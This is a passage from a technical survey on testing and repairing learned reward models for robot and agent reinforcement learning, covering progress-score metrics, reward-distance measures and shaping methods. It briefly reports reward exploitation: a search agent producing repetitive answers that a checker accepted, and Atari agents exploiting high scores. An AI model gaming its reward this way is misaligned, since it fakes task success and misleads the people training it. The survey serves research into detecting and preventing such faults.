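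Hand-set rewards for each turn can also fail. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained an airline customer-service agent that initially succeeded 58 per cent of the time. Training on the final outcome raised this to 68 per cent, while adding rewards for individual turns lowered it to 54. The researchers attribute 70 per cent of the gap between these two results to a different learning rate, so the comparison is weak evidence about the rewards themselves. One of the rewards gave 0.3 for looking up information, although lookups were equally common in successful and failed attempts. Success reached 69.5 per cent after the researchers matched the rewards to how well each kind of turn predicted success.

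*RSPO* (2026) warns that many step rewards for agents can conflict with the reward for the final outcome. One way to avoid this conflict is to reward changes in an estimate of the outcome, as *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) does for search agents. According to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), the guarantee for potential-based shaping still holds under its usual conditions when the estimate depends on the whole conversation so far.

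Another option is to use the step score without training on it. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) measures progress by how much more likely a trained agent is to take an action than the model it started from, and uses this measure to choose between attempts and find where failed attempts went wrong.

### Where the likeness to robots and games ends

A robot's reward may mislead it because a wall stands between it and a nearby goal, or because a bad grip looks like a good one. Text has no physical distance, and a dip in reward during a written solution more often comes from the limits of the model that judges or completes the solution. Each new step also makes the text longer, so a language model can't return to an earlier state. But it can still repeat a step without making progress if the reward model scores the repeated step as highly as the original.

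Testing a step is also much easier in text. Engineers can copy a half-finished solution and have a model continue it hundreds of times. To do the same with a real robot, they would have to recreate the bad grip before every attempt.

The most important difference is that many language tasks have answers that a program can check. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes Search-R1, which trains a search agent only on whether its final answer exactly matches the correct one. This sparse reward has no dips or local peaks along the way, but a model can still exploit it. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, the model began producing long, repetitive answers that the checker accepted, and training collapsed within five updates.

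For tool-using agents, the difference is smaller. A cancelled booking is a setback that the agent can't undo by writing another line. Many requests also have no single answer to check. *CM2* (2026) handles such requests with detailed checklists but gives out rewards sparingly to keep training stable. Its 8-billion-parameter model scored 8 points higher on a customer-service test than the same model trained only on examples.

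## How can one tell whether a reward model tracks progress?

### What value-order correlation misses

Training a robot on a faulty reward model can waste days, so engineers want to find the faults first. A common check for robot video is value-order correlation (VOC). Ma and colleagues introduced it because training a policy for each of their more than 300 tasks would have required a lot of resources. Before that, researchers mostly judged by eye whether the score curves for a few videos rose smoothly.

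For T frames with no ties,

VOC = 1 − 6Σd² / (T(T² − 1))

where d is the difference between a frame's rank by score and its rank in time. Suppose five frames score 0.20, 0.40, 0.61, 0.60 and 0.80. The third and fourth frames are each one place out, so Σd² is 2 and VOC is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If the scores are 0.20, 0.40, 0.79, 0.41 and 0.80, VOC is still 0.9, although the dip is now 0.38 deep instead of 0.01. In a video of 30 frames, the number Ma and colleagues used, a single swap of this kind gives a VOC of 0.9996.

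Some researchers correlate the scores themselves with elapsed time. This version gives 0.97 for the shallow dip and 0.72 for the deep one, but it also penalizes scores that rise at every step but at an uneven pace. A model that ignores the video and outputs only the elapsed time gets 1.0 on both versions.

The example of the robot that gripped a cup badly and tried again shows a further problem. For each of the three scores in that example, the table gives the VOC over the six listed moments and the rank correlation with the correct score.

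| Score | VOC | Correlation with the correct score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct score | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Image score | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Time score | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The correct score and the image score have the same VOC, even though the correct score falls at the bad grip and the image score rises. Wang and colleagues note that VOC can penalize a correct drop in the score. They instead measure how well the predictions rank-correlate with labels that fall during mistakes (last column). The correct score ranks first on this measure, but the clock still gets 0.90 because the robot makes progress during most of the attempt.

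Rank correlation is also a poor measure of jitter. On the bottle task, an earlier model, SARM, had a higher rank correlation with the labels than Wang and colleagues' model (0.978 against 0.959), but its errors in the frame-to-frame change in slope were about three times as large. If a robot's reward were the change in score, that jitter would become part of the reward.

### Testing reward models on real failures

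In November 2026, Liang and colleagues published RRM-Bench-1K, a set of 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures are ones that such policies make. Annotators split each instruction into units, such as putting one book on a shelf, and marked when the robot completed, failed or undid each unit. A program then turned these marks into a correct score over time. The score drops if the robot knocks the book off the shelf, for example, and in more than half of the attempts the score drops at least once.

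Four groups of videos, which the researchers call contrast suites, separate real success from things that usually accompany it:

- Action–Effect: the robot makes the right movement without the result, such as wiping a table and leaving the stain.
- Semantic/Ordered Constraint: the robot handles an object well but chooses the wrong object, place or order.
- Persistence/Reversal: the robot achieves part of the task and then loses it.
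- Visibility: the camera view hides the evidence needed to judge the attempt.

The researchers tested 27 evaluators, 19 of them reward models specialised for robots. For each second in which the correct score changed, they checked whether the evaluator's score moved the same way. The correct score fell in 1,702 of 17,381 such seconds, or 9.8 per cent. They measured performance on these falls with F1, which combines precision P, the share of predicted falls that are real, with recall R, the share of real falls that the evaluator detects:

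F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table gives results from a single camera. It includes two large robot reward models, Flora-Rewarder and VLAC-Cut, and GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI that received all the frames in order.

| Evaluator | VOC | Precision on falls | Recall on falls | F1 on falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time alone | 1.000 | – | 0 | 0 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.209 | 0.044 | 0.072 |
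| TOPReward | 0.379 | 0.111 | 0.503 | 0.182 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.181 | 0.263 | 0.214 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.915 | 0.172 | 0.472 | 0.252 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.695 | 0.276 | 0.268 | 0.272 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.366 |

GPT-6.1 Sol had the best F1 on falls in the main test, but it missed three quarters of them. A program that predicted a fall every second would have a precision of 0.098, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.178, which is far better than RoboReward's F1 and about the same as TOPReward's.

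These two models fail in opposite ways. RoboReward's score rarely moved, while TOPReward's fell in 44 per cent of the seconds in which the task advanced. For the median specialised model, the figure was 25 per cent. At that rate, a robot's score would fall about five times during 20 seconds of steady progress.

VOC predicted these errors poorly. Among the 18 specialised models that could work from a single camera, its rank correlation with F1 on falls was 0.38. In 52 of the 153 pairs of these models, the model with the higher VOC had the lower F1.

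Some missed falls matter more than others. About half of the 1,702 falls mark the end of a failed attempt at a step. The labelling program gives temporary credit during such an attempt and withdraws it afterwards, so a reward model that never gave the credit is counted as missing the fall. Another 41 per cent follow a drop or a failed release. The general-purpose models detected these much more often than their overall rate of predicting falls would explain, but they barely beat that rate on the 54 falls that came after a robot put something in the wrong place. In one video, a robot released a product into the wrong basket, and the score from Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, rose to full progress.

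A model can also detect falls relatively well and still score failed attempts too highly. The researchers took 34 failed attempts from the first two suites and counted how many had a final score at least as high as the median for full successes at the same task. The share was 3 per cent for Flora-Rewarder and 9 per cent for Robometer, but 50 per cent for VLAC-Cut, which had the best F1 on falls of any specialised model using one camera.

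The evaluators were much better at ranking whole attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol ranked the most complete attempt first 85 per cent of the time, and every attempt in Robometer's top-scoring tenth was a full success, compared with 47 per cent of a random selection.

The results also depend on how engineers query a model. All seven general-purpose models detected more falls, but raised more false alarms, when they compared two neighbouring moments than when they scored the whole video. On 205 clips, using three camera views instead of one raised GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 on falls from 0.348 to 0.514 when it compared moments. The benchmark did not involve training any robots, so it measures how often these errors occur but not how much harm they do.

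### Measuring the distance between two rewards

In a simulator, researchers often know the true reward and can compare a learned reward with it directly. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains why subtracting one from the other is misleading. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but not which policies are better. Multiplying the same reward by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two rewards that are almost equal but rank policies in opposite orders.

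EPIC, a measure that Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, avoids both problems. It first converts each reward R into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A drawn at random from a chosen distribution. This step removes potential-based shaping. If a designer has added γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, the average of γR(s′, A, S′) contains −γΦ(s′) and the average of −R(s, A, S′) contains +Φ(s), which cancel the addition. The last term cancels the averages of Φ that remain. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a set of moves and converts it into a distance:

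distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

Because EPIC removes shaping before it compares rewards, it cannot distinguish good shaping from bad. In the corridor described earlier, an agent that looks one step ahead stalls if the potential has a dip but walks to the goal if the potential is V*. EPIC gives both shaped rewards a distance of zero from the true reward. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls this property crucial, because rewards that differ only by such shaping have the same best policies. But it also means that EPIC misses differences that affect what an agent will learn in limited time.

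In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) trained agents to steer between bouncing balls. Agents trained on the true reward had an average return of 9.6, while those trained on a shaped version had 12.0. The distance between the two rewards was zero, and it would also have been zero if shaping had lowered the return.

### What the distances are good for

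Distance measures can show that a reward favours the wrong behaviour, even when the agent trained alongside it looks competent. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards for a maze in which a point must go round a wall. The table shows each learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, measured on random movements, and the agents' true return.

| How the reward was learned | EPIC distance | Agent trained alongside it | New agents |
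|---|---|---|---|
| From reward labels | 0.036 | – | −5.5 |
| From preferences | 0.069 | – | −5.6 |
| Adversarial imitation, states only | 0.572 | −5.4 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial imitation, states and actions | 0.776 | −5.1 | −30.7 |

New agents trained on the true reward had a return of −5.2. The rewards learned by adversarial imitation worked for the agents trained alongside them but not for new agents, as these rewards' large distances showed.

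The distance can miss errors in a reward if the moves used to measure it rarely reach them. Gleave and colleagues also built a reward identical to the true reward except for a false peak on the far side of the wall. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on random movements and less than 0.0001 on an expert's, because neither came near the peak often enough. On a mixture of the two, the distance was 0.397. New agents trained on this reward did very badly, with a return of −30.4.

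EPIC also combines states at random, so a reward model may have to score a robot that jumps across the room in one step, where a learned reward is likely to be arbitrary. Wulfe and colleagues' alternative, DARD, uses a model of the environment to keep the moves close to possible ones. In a simulated arm task, agents had a return of 33 when trained on a reward learned from preferences and 82 when trained on one learned from labels. On random movements, EPIC wrongly placed the preference reward slightly closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.165 against 0.182 for the label reward. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the preference reward and 0.050 for the label reward.

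DARD becomes sensitive to noise when all the moves available from a state earn nearly the same reward, as happens when the reward is smooth and the time steps are short. A progress score for a robot filmed many times a second is one example.

Skalse and colleagues' STARC distance also ignores how a reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes if the average stays the same. One version converts each reward into the advantages of a fixed policy before comparing them. The researchers prove that the STARC distance sets both an upper and a lower limit on the worst-case regret, while EPIC sets neither under their definition of regret. However, STARC depends on how the environment works, so its result may not carry over to another environment.

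### When nobody knows the true reward

All three distances require the true reward or a good stand-in, which engineers rarely have outside simulators. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), which requires only pairs of attempts in which one is better. The method assumes that the better attempts come from an expert and uses them to estimate the value of each action. It then trains a policy to imitate the worse attempts and improves it in small steps toward the expert, producing a series of policies in a known order of quality. PPAC is the rank correlation between that order and the order of the policies' returns under the reward model.

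The researchers tested PPAC on five hand-made rewards in a grid world with a key and a door. The true reward scored 0.98, and so did a version with potential-based shaping. Adding a small bonus for visiting the wrong cell lowered the score to 0.64, and a large bonus lowered it to 0.48. A constant reward scored −0.94. PPAC detected the distracting bonus without access to the true reward, though only in rewards with simple, deliberate faults. Like the distances, PPAC cannot detect bad shaping. It also needs a good estimate of the expert's values, and it tests the reward only in situations that appear in the recorded attempts.

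Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, also remove shaping, but to make a reward easier for people to inspect. They search for a potential that makes the reward as simple as possible, meaning either close to zero on most moves or changing little from one move to the next. In a ten-by-ten grid, they hid a reward for reaching one corner under random shaping, and their method recovered something close to the original.

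Rewards learned from preferences still looked noisy after being simplified with potential shaping. The remaining noise is probably a real error, because no potential could remove it. Jenner and Gleave caution that the simplified reward may be easier or harder to learn from than the original. An engineer should therefore use the simplified reward to see where the reward leads and the original to see what the agent will encounter on the way.

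### A sequence of tests

Engineers can start with tests that need only recordings and leave training the agent until last. The easiest is to plot the reward the agent will receive, whether that is the model's score or the change in score, for several successes, failures and attempts that include a retry. The plots make dips, plateaus and high-scoring failures easy to see. If the agent will receive the score itself, engineers should also check that waiting near the goal would not earn more than finishing. The plots do not cover states that nobody recorded.

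Every summary score for a reward model should be compared with the score that elapsed time alone would get. If elapsed time does as well, the model's score is no evidence that it responds to the task. A better score shows only that the model uses some other information, which may still be the wrong information. Scoring the same video with a different instruction is a useful second control.

False dips and missed setbacks need separate counts, because a useless model can have higher overall accuracy than one that detects some setbacks. Suppose a task advances in 90 seconds out of 100 and goes backward in the other 10. A model that always predicts an advance is right 90 per cent of the time. A model that detects half of the setbacks but has false dips in a quarter of the other seconds is right only 72.5 per cent of the time. Separate counts also let the engineer weight the two errors according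 to how the model will be used, since a false dip penalizes a correct move and a missed setback leaves the robot with credit for progress it has lost. The counts require someone to label the setbacks by hand, preferably with their causes, and they omit the depth and length of each dip, which help determine whether an agent can get past it.

Next, the engineer should watch the failures with the highest scores, because training will tend to make them more common. An average can hide these failures. Robometer, for example, separated most successes from failures, but training with its rewards made a robot open the wrong drawer more often. This test covers only recorded failures, so it would miss a high-scoring failure that no robot has yet produced.

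The last test is to freeze the reward model, train several new agents on it from scratch, and judge them by the true reward or by watching what they do. Testing only the agent that trained alongside the reward model is not enough, because McKinney and colleagues found that new agents could get worse as the original agents improved. This is the only one of these tests that shows whether a dip or plateau stops an agent from learning. It also takes the most compute, and an agent may fail because of the training algorithm rather than the reward model.

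Comparing predicted returns helps to show why an agent failed. If the failed agent collects more predicted reward than a successful attempt, the reward model ranks the wrong behaviour higher. If it collects less, the model ranks the two correctly and the agent has failed to find the better one. The most likely causes are then dips or plateaus in the predicted reward, or poor training settings. Trying another algorithm or starting some episodes near the goal can help tell these apart.

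An agent can pass a test even if its learned reward is wrong. In Gleave and colleagues' example, people prefer outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward model ranks them A, C, B. An agent following this reward goes to A and passes, but if A later becomes unreachable, it will choose C, the worst outcome. Gleave and colleagues therefore also trained agents on the same learned rewards in a second maze, with the wall in a different place.

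## Which repairs work, and what do they cost?

When engineers find a fault in a reward model through testing, they can change how they turn its score into a reward, how long they use the model, what it learns, or how much they rely on it. Changing how the score becomes a reward usually takes the least work, because they can keep the existing model.

### Using the score as a potential

Engineers can use the reward model's score as a potential Φ and add the resulting shaping reward to a true reward for success. By the shaping theorem, errors in the score then cannot change which policy is best. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* tests how poor the score can be before it stops helping.

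The method uses a vision-language model small enough to run on a single graphics card. The model receives a description of the goal and two images from the agent's attempts, and picks the image closer to the goal. A second network learns a score from these choices with the Bradley–Terry loss. The method maps this score to the range from 0 to 0.9 and uses it as the potential. Success earns 1, which is above this range, so a step that reaches the goal always has a positive reward.

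The labels were often wrong. On seven simulated robot tasks, the model's accuracy ranged from 47.7 to 75.3 per cent, while always picking the same side would be right 49.5 per cent of the time. On the five tasks where the model beat chance, agents with the potential learned faster than agents with the success reward alone. Adding a score learned from the same kind of labels directly to the success reward worked about as well as the potential on two of those five tasks, but kept agents from learning good policies on the other three.

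On the two tasks where the labels were no better than chance, the potential still helped slightly. The researchers then replaced the model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. When every answer was wrong, the agents started slowly but eventually overtook agents trained on the success reward alone, perhaps because the shaping made them explore more. The gains became clear when about 60 per cent of the answers were right.

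The theorem does not guarantee fast learning, and the agents learned more slowly and less reliably on the three kitchen tasks than on the simpler ones. The method also needs a true success signal. Without one, someone has to judge each attempt, or engineers have to train a success classifier, whose errors become errors in the reward. Luo and colleagues trained robots with such a classifier, and the robots learned to open the wrong drawer.

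### Shifting the potential by a constant

A good potential can still teach slowly if its rewards don't suit the agent's initial estimates. Suppose γ is 0.95 and the agent expects a return of 1 from every action. A correct move that earns 0.02 then appears to be worth only 0.02 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.97, which is less than an untried action. Müller and Kudenko correct this mismatch by shifting the potential of every state except the final ones:

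Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) − b/(1 − γ), with b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

Here Q₀ is the agent's initial estimate for every action and r is the usual reward per step. The shift adds b to the reward at every step except the last. With this choice of b, an action that raises the potential enough has a higher estimate after one try than an untried action, so the agent repeats it.

One experiment tested three initial estimates and several shifts in a grid world with a reward only at the goal. For each estimate, only the matching shift led to the best policy within 250,000 steps.

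The drawback appears at the end of the episode. Suppose each step earns −1, the initial estimates are zero and γ is 0.95. Then b is 1, and the formula lowers the potential by 20. The final potential stays at zero, so ending the episode anywhere brings a sudden gain of about 20, which an untrained agent may try to get. In the grid world with these settings, some runs learned very quickly, while others kept returning to a place where the time limit had once ended an episode.

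With neural networks, the initial estimates vary from state to state and change during training, so engineers have to find b by trial and error, and a bad choice can greatly reduce performance. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, performance was near zero with every positive b the researchers tried, probably because dropping the pole brought the agent a large immediate gain.

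A positive potential gives negative rewards for small improvements, and shifting it by a constant can't fix this without also rewarding some small losses. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem by using 32 to the power of Φ(s) as the potential. With γ = 0.99 and no other reward, a step from a score of 0.8 must normally raise it by more than 0.008 to earn a positive shaping reward. With the exponential form, a rise of 0.003 is enough at any score. Multiplying the potential by a constant doesn't change this threshold, so engineers can still scale the potential to keep it below the reward for success.

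### Fading the shaping out

Another way to stop a faulty score from determining the final policy is to use it only early in training. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) developed such a method after finding a flaw in an earlier one.

The earlier method, by Harutyunyan and colleagues, was meant to turn any advice (an extra reward for actions that an expert recommends) into a potential. It learns a potential Φ(s, a) for each action in each state, chosen so that the shaping reward eventually equals the advice. But the sum of the shaping rewards telescopes to −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions and so changes their ranking. The agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before it compares them. Harutyunyan and colleagues believed that it needed to add back only the potential's initial value, which was zero, so they omitted this step.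 Behboudian and colleagues show that the agent must add the current value, which changes throughout training.

One test used a grid of four cells and advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. The original method never settled on the shortest route, even with more exploration, while the corrected one did. But when the advice was good, the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent without any advice.

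When the agent first follows the advice, all the potentials are zero, so it gets no shaping reward. The potential of the recommended action then falls, for example to −0.1. The agent adds this potential to its estimate of the action's value, so the action now looks worse than one it has never tried.

Behboudian and colleagues' own method, Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, does not change the reward. The agent learns one set of estimates from the true reward and another from the advice. To choose an action, it multiplies the advice estimate by a weight and adds the result to the other estimate. The weight falls in equal steps from 1 to zero over the first C episodes, and after that the agent uses only the estimates from the true reward. With good advice, it learned faster than an agent without advice in a 20-by-20 grid and in Cart Pole. With bad advice in the four-cell grid, it still found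 the best route.

The designer has to choose C, and the best value depends on how good the advice is. In the four-cell grid, the researchers tried several values and used C = 5 for the bad advice and C = 50 for the good advice. An engineer who doesn't know whether a reward model is reliable would have to repeat the training to set C this way.

Fading out a bonus can also remove help that the agent still needs. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Forbes, Wang and colleagues trained agents in Montezuma's Revenge with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states and faded it to zero by the middle of training. The agents did well at first, but their scores fell sharply as the bonus approached zero and never recovered.

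Converting the bonus to a potential also failed. One conversion subtracted all of an episode's bonuses on its last step, adjusted for discounting, and agents trained this way never scored a point. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 after 1,000 steps requires a penalty of about 23,000.

Forbes and colleagues instead adjust the bonus only when it would make an action that looks bad under the true reward look good, or the reverse. The best version phased in this correction during training and outperformed the unmodified bonus. The correction relies on the agent's estimates of the true return, which are poor early in training. The researchers tested it with an exploration bonus, not a learned progress score.

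### Teaching the model about setbacks

Changing the formula doesn't make the score more accurate. If the reward model raises its score while a robot loses progress, engineers need to train it on real setbacks, but it is hard to decide what score a setback such as a dropped cup should get. *Event2Reward* avoids assigning scores by labelling only which of two moments in a recording shows more progress.

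Annotators mark when progress stalled, went backward or recovered. For a drop followed by a recovery, let p_a be the score just before the drop, p_r the score after the recovery and p_t the score in between. The loss is

loss = max(0, p_t − min(p_a, p_r) + m)²

where m is a small margin. If p_a is 0.60, p_r is 0.65 and m is 0.10, a score of 0.55 after the drop gives a loss of 0.0025, while any score up to 0.50 gives none. Successful demonstrations still get ordinary time labels, which set the overall scale.

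Time labels and relations between moments are both necessary. On four simulated tasks, the success rate averaged over training was 36.7 per cent with both and 19.6 per cent with time labels alone. Replacing the relations with preferences between whole attempts gave 19.4 per cent, no better than time labels alone. A model trained further on relations alone ordered moments correctly more often than the others, but its scores varied by only about 0.002 within a recording, so the agent received almost no shaping reward.

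The next table gives final success rates on four groups of ten simulated robot tasks from the LIBERO collection. The researchers adapted Robometer and Event2Reward to each group with the same 200 recordings.

| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 36.8% | 47.4% | 66.4% | 26.8% |
| Robometer | 34.0% | 60.6% | 56.4% | 40.9% |
| Event2Reward | 46.9% | 72.2% | 76.3% | 54.6% |

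After 30 minutes of training on real robots, Event2Reward's average success rate was 22.2 percentage points higher than Robometer's on insertion tasks and 8.3 points higher on object handling.

Adapting the model to a new real-world task took five successful and five flawed attempts, plus about a minute to mark the events. That small effort depends on earlier work, including pretraining on about 20,000 hours of video and labelling events in a large collection of robot recordings. Training on those event labels may not be essential for every task, since skipping it on the Object tasks lowered final success only from 72.2 to 70.1 per cent.

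The model still misses many setbacks. In a test on 46 failed attempts, a version trained with time labels alone satisfied 41.6 per cent of the relations, and training with both kinds of label raised this to only 54.5 per cent. The annotation rules also don't count a missed grasp as a setback unless the robot was already holding the object. The retry labels used by ReTVL are a closer match for a robot that must let go of a bad grip.

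Other projects do assign numbers to setbacks, by counting subtasks. In an example from *Grana* (2026), a robot has finished six of nine subtasks and loses a screw during the seventh. The label for the seventh drops to zero, while the first six keep their credit, so the total is 6/9. For the next 19 seconds, the robot picks up a drill, carries it to the empty hole and puts it back, and the total stays at 6/9. It rises only as the robot retrieves and inserts the screw, whereas a time-based label would have risen throughout.

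*RoboFailAtlas* (2026) also removes the credit for a finished step if the robot undoes it, but still counts an object that the robot has deliberately put down in the right place. A vision-language model lists the steps that are complete and still valid, and a program calculates the score from the list. The method assesses each recording at no more than 16 moments, so it may miss a brief setback.

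### Scoring a task by stages

Time labels are also unreliable when nothing goes wrong, because people work at different speeds. Suppose one person folds a shirt in 60 seconds and has it flat after 20, while another takes 120 seconds and has it flat after 80. Time labels give the same flat shirt a score of 0.33 in one recording and 0.67 in the other. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that such labels for a flat shirt can range from 0.2 to 0.8.

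One remedy is to have people mark where each stage begins and ends in every recording. A program then calculates the average share of time each stage takes and uses it to give every recording the same score at the same boundary. For example, if flattening a shirt takes one third of one recording and two thirds of another, the average is one half, so a flat shirt scores 0.5 in both. Within a stage, the score rises steadily with time. One part of the reward model learns to recognise the stage, and another estimates progress within it.

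The researchers used the scores to decide which parts of 200 hours of demonstrations a robot should copy. The table shows how many of 12 attempts succeeded.

| Training | From a flat shirt | From a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Copy everything equally | 1 | 0 |
| Copy only demonstrations under two minutes | 7 | 0 |
| Weight by a model trained on time labels | 6 | 3 |
| Weight by stage scores | 10 | 8 |

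People had to mark the stages in 700 recordings. They also left out recordings with serious mistakes, so the model learned about losses of progress from frames played backwards. When trained without the reversed frames, it predicted progress in new demonstrations just as accurately but recognised only 9 of 12 failed robot attempts instead of all 12. An engineer who tested the model only on demonstrations would have missed this difference.

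A later version, *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), removes the need to mark stages for each new task. It trains a network to recognise 21 basic actions, such as pouring or pulling, that recur in many tasks. The paper then uses the scores as rewards for robots learning from their own attempts. All the robots below started from the same policy and went through three rounds of further training.

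| Reward in further training | Flat shorts | Crumpled shorts | Whiteboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 7/12 | 4/12 | 10/20 |
| Success or failure only | 7/12 | 2/12 | 11/20 |
| Robometer, adapted to the tasks | 10/12 | 5/12 | 13/20 |
| SARM2 | 12/12 | 8/12 | 18/20 |

The drop from four successes to two on crumpled shorts could easily be chance, but the success signal alone gave almost no improvement on any of the three tasks.

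### Relying less on the model's judgements

Vision-language models make many mistakes when they compare images, and a reward model trained on their answers can learn those mistakes. *GoalLadder* (Zakharov and Whiteson, 2025) uses the answers to choose a target picture instead of training a reward model on them. The program keeps up to ten pictures from the agent's attempts that might show the goal. A vision-language model repeatedly compares pairs of these pictures, and each result changes their Elo ratings, as a game result does for chess players. The agent's reward is minus the distance between its current view and the top-rated picture. The program updates this target every 5,000 steps.

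The expected score of picture i against picture j depends on their ratings e_i and e_j:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((e_j − e_i)/C))

With the usual chess settings, a picture rated 200 points above another has an expected score of 0.76. If the model wrongly prefers the other picture once, each rating changes by about 24 points, and the better picture still leads by about 151. Later comparisons can widen the lead again. In ordinary reward learning, the wrong label would stay in the training data.

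GoalLadder averaged a success rate of about 95 per cent on seven simulated control tasks, compared with about 45 per cent for the next best method that used a vision-language model. It needed about 4,500 queries on the robot tasks. A method that learns from preferences needed about 15,000 to do as well, even with error-free labels. Each result comes from only three training runs.

This repair suits a reward model that prefers the wrong final state. It doesn't help with detours, because the reward is still a distance between images. If a robot is holding a cup against a closed cupboard door, backing away moves it further from the target image. An image of the retreat may never win enough comparisons to become the target. The repair also requires a goal that is recognisable from a single image.

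People can also correct the model as the agent learns. In Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments, continued labelling removed high scores that the agent had begun to exploit. Labelling the agent's attempts only once takes less work. Chen and colleagues had people annotate about 100 attempts by their weakest policy, retrained SARM2 on them, and used no further progress labels. This covers an early policy's mistakes but not new ones that appear later, and the experiment doesn't show how much the labels contributed.

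Averaging an ensemble of reward models costs several times as much computation and removes only the errors that the models don't share.

### Choosing a repair

The best choice depends on the fault and on whether the engineers have a reliable way to recognise success.

| Fault | Repair to try first | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering near the goal | Use the score as a potential beside a true success reward | A reliable check for success |
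| Dip during a useful retreat | Retrain on marked retries | Recordings in which a retreat leads to success |
| Score stays high after a setback | Retrain on relations between events | Recordings of real setbacks |
| Plateau | Score the task by stages, or add a bonus for unfamiliar states | Stage labels, or more exploration |
| Local peak at a wrong outcome | Add a true success reward, or label the agent's own attempts | A reliable check for success, or continuing human work |

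Using the score as a potential is worth trying for dips and local peaks too, because it makes finishing the task the best policy again. But the agent may still fail to cross the dip. If it stalls, the engineers need better labels, demonstrations of the crossing or an algorithm that explores more. A potential doesn't help on a plateau, because it rewards changes in score and a plateau has none. If the local peak comes from handling the wrong object and the engineers have a simulator, re-rendering the scene with that object back in place takes less work than collecting new labels.

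Without a reliable check for success, using the score to choose which demonstrations to copy is safer than training an agent on it by trial and error. Stage scores and ReTVL both worked well for this. A wrong score may still give a bad action too much weight, but the training doesn't steer the robot toward new situations that the model overrates.

A sparse reward is often the better choice when the agent already succeeds fairly often and attempts are short. If one attempt in five succeeds, a batch of 16 contains at least one success 97 per cent of the time, so the agent can learn from nearly every batch. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, only 1.6 per cent of batches contain a success. A sparse reward is also often the better choice for many language tasks with answers that a program can check, where Gao and colleagues' repaired step rewards added little.

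Long tasks are an exception, because even an agent that succeeds one time in three may not learn which of its many actions mattered. For any task, engineers can train another agent for comparison, using the same budget but only the success reward. On two of the four groups of LIBERO tasks, that agent would have beaten the one trained with Robometer.
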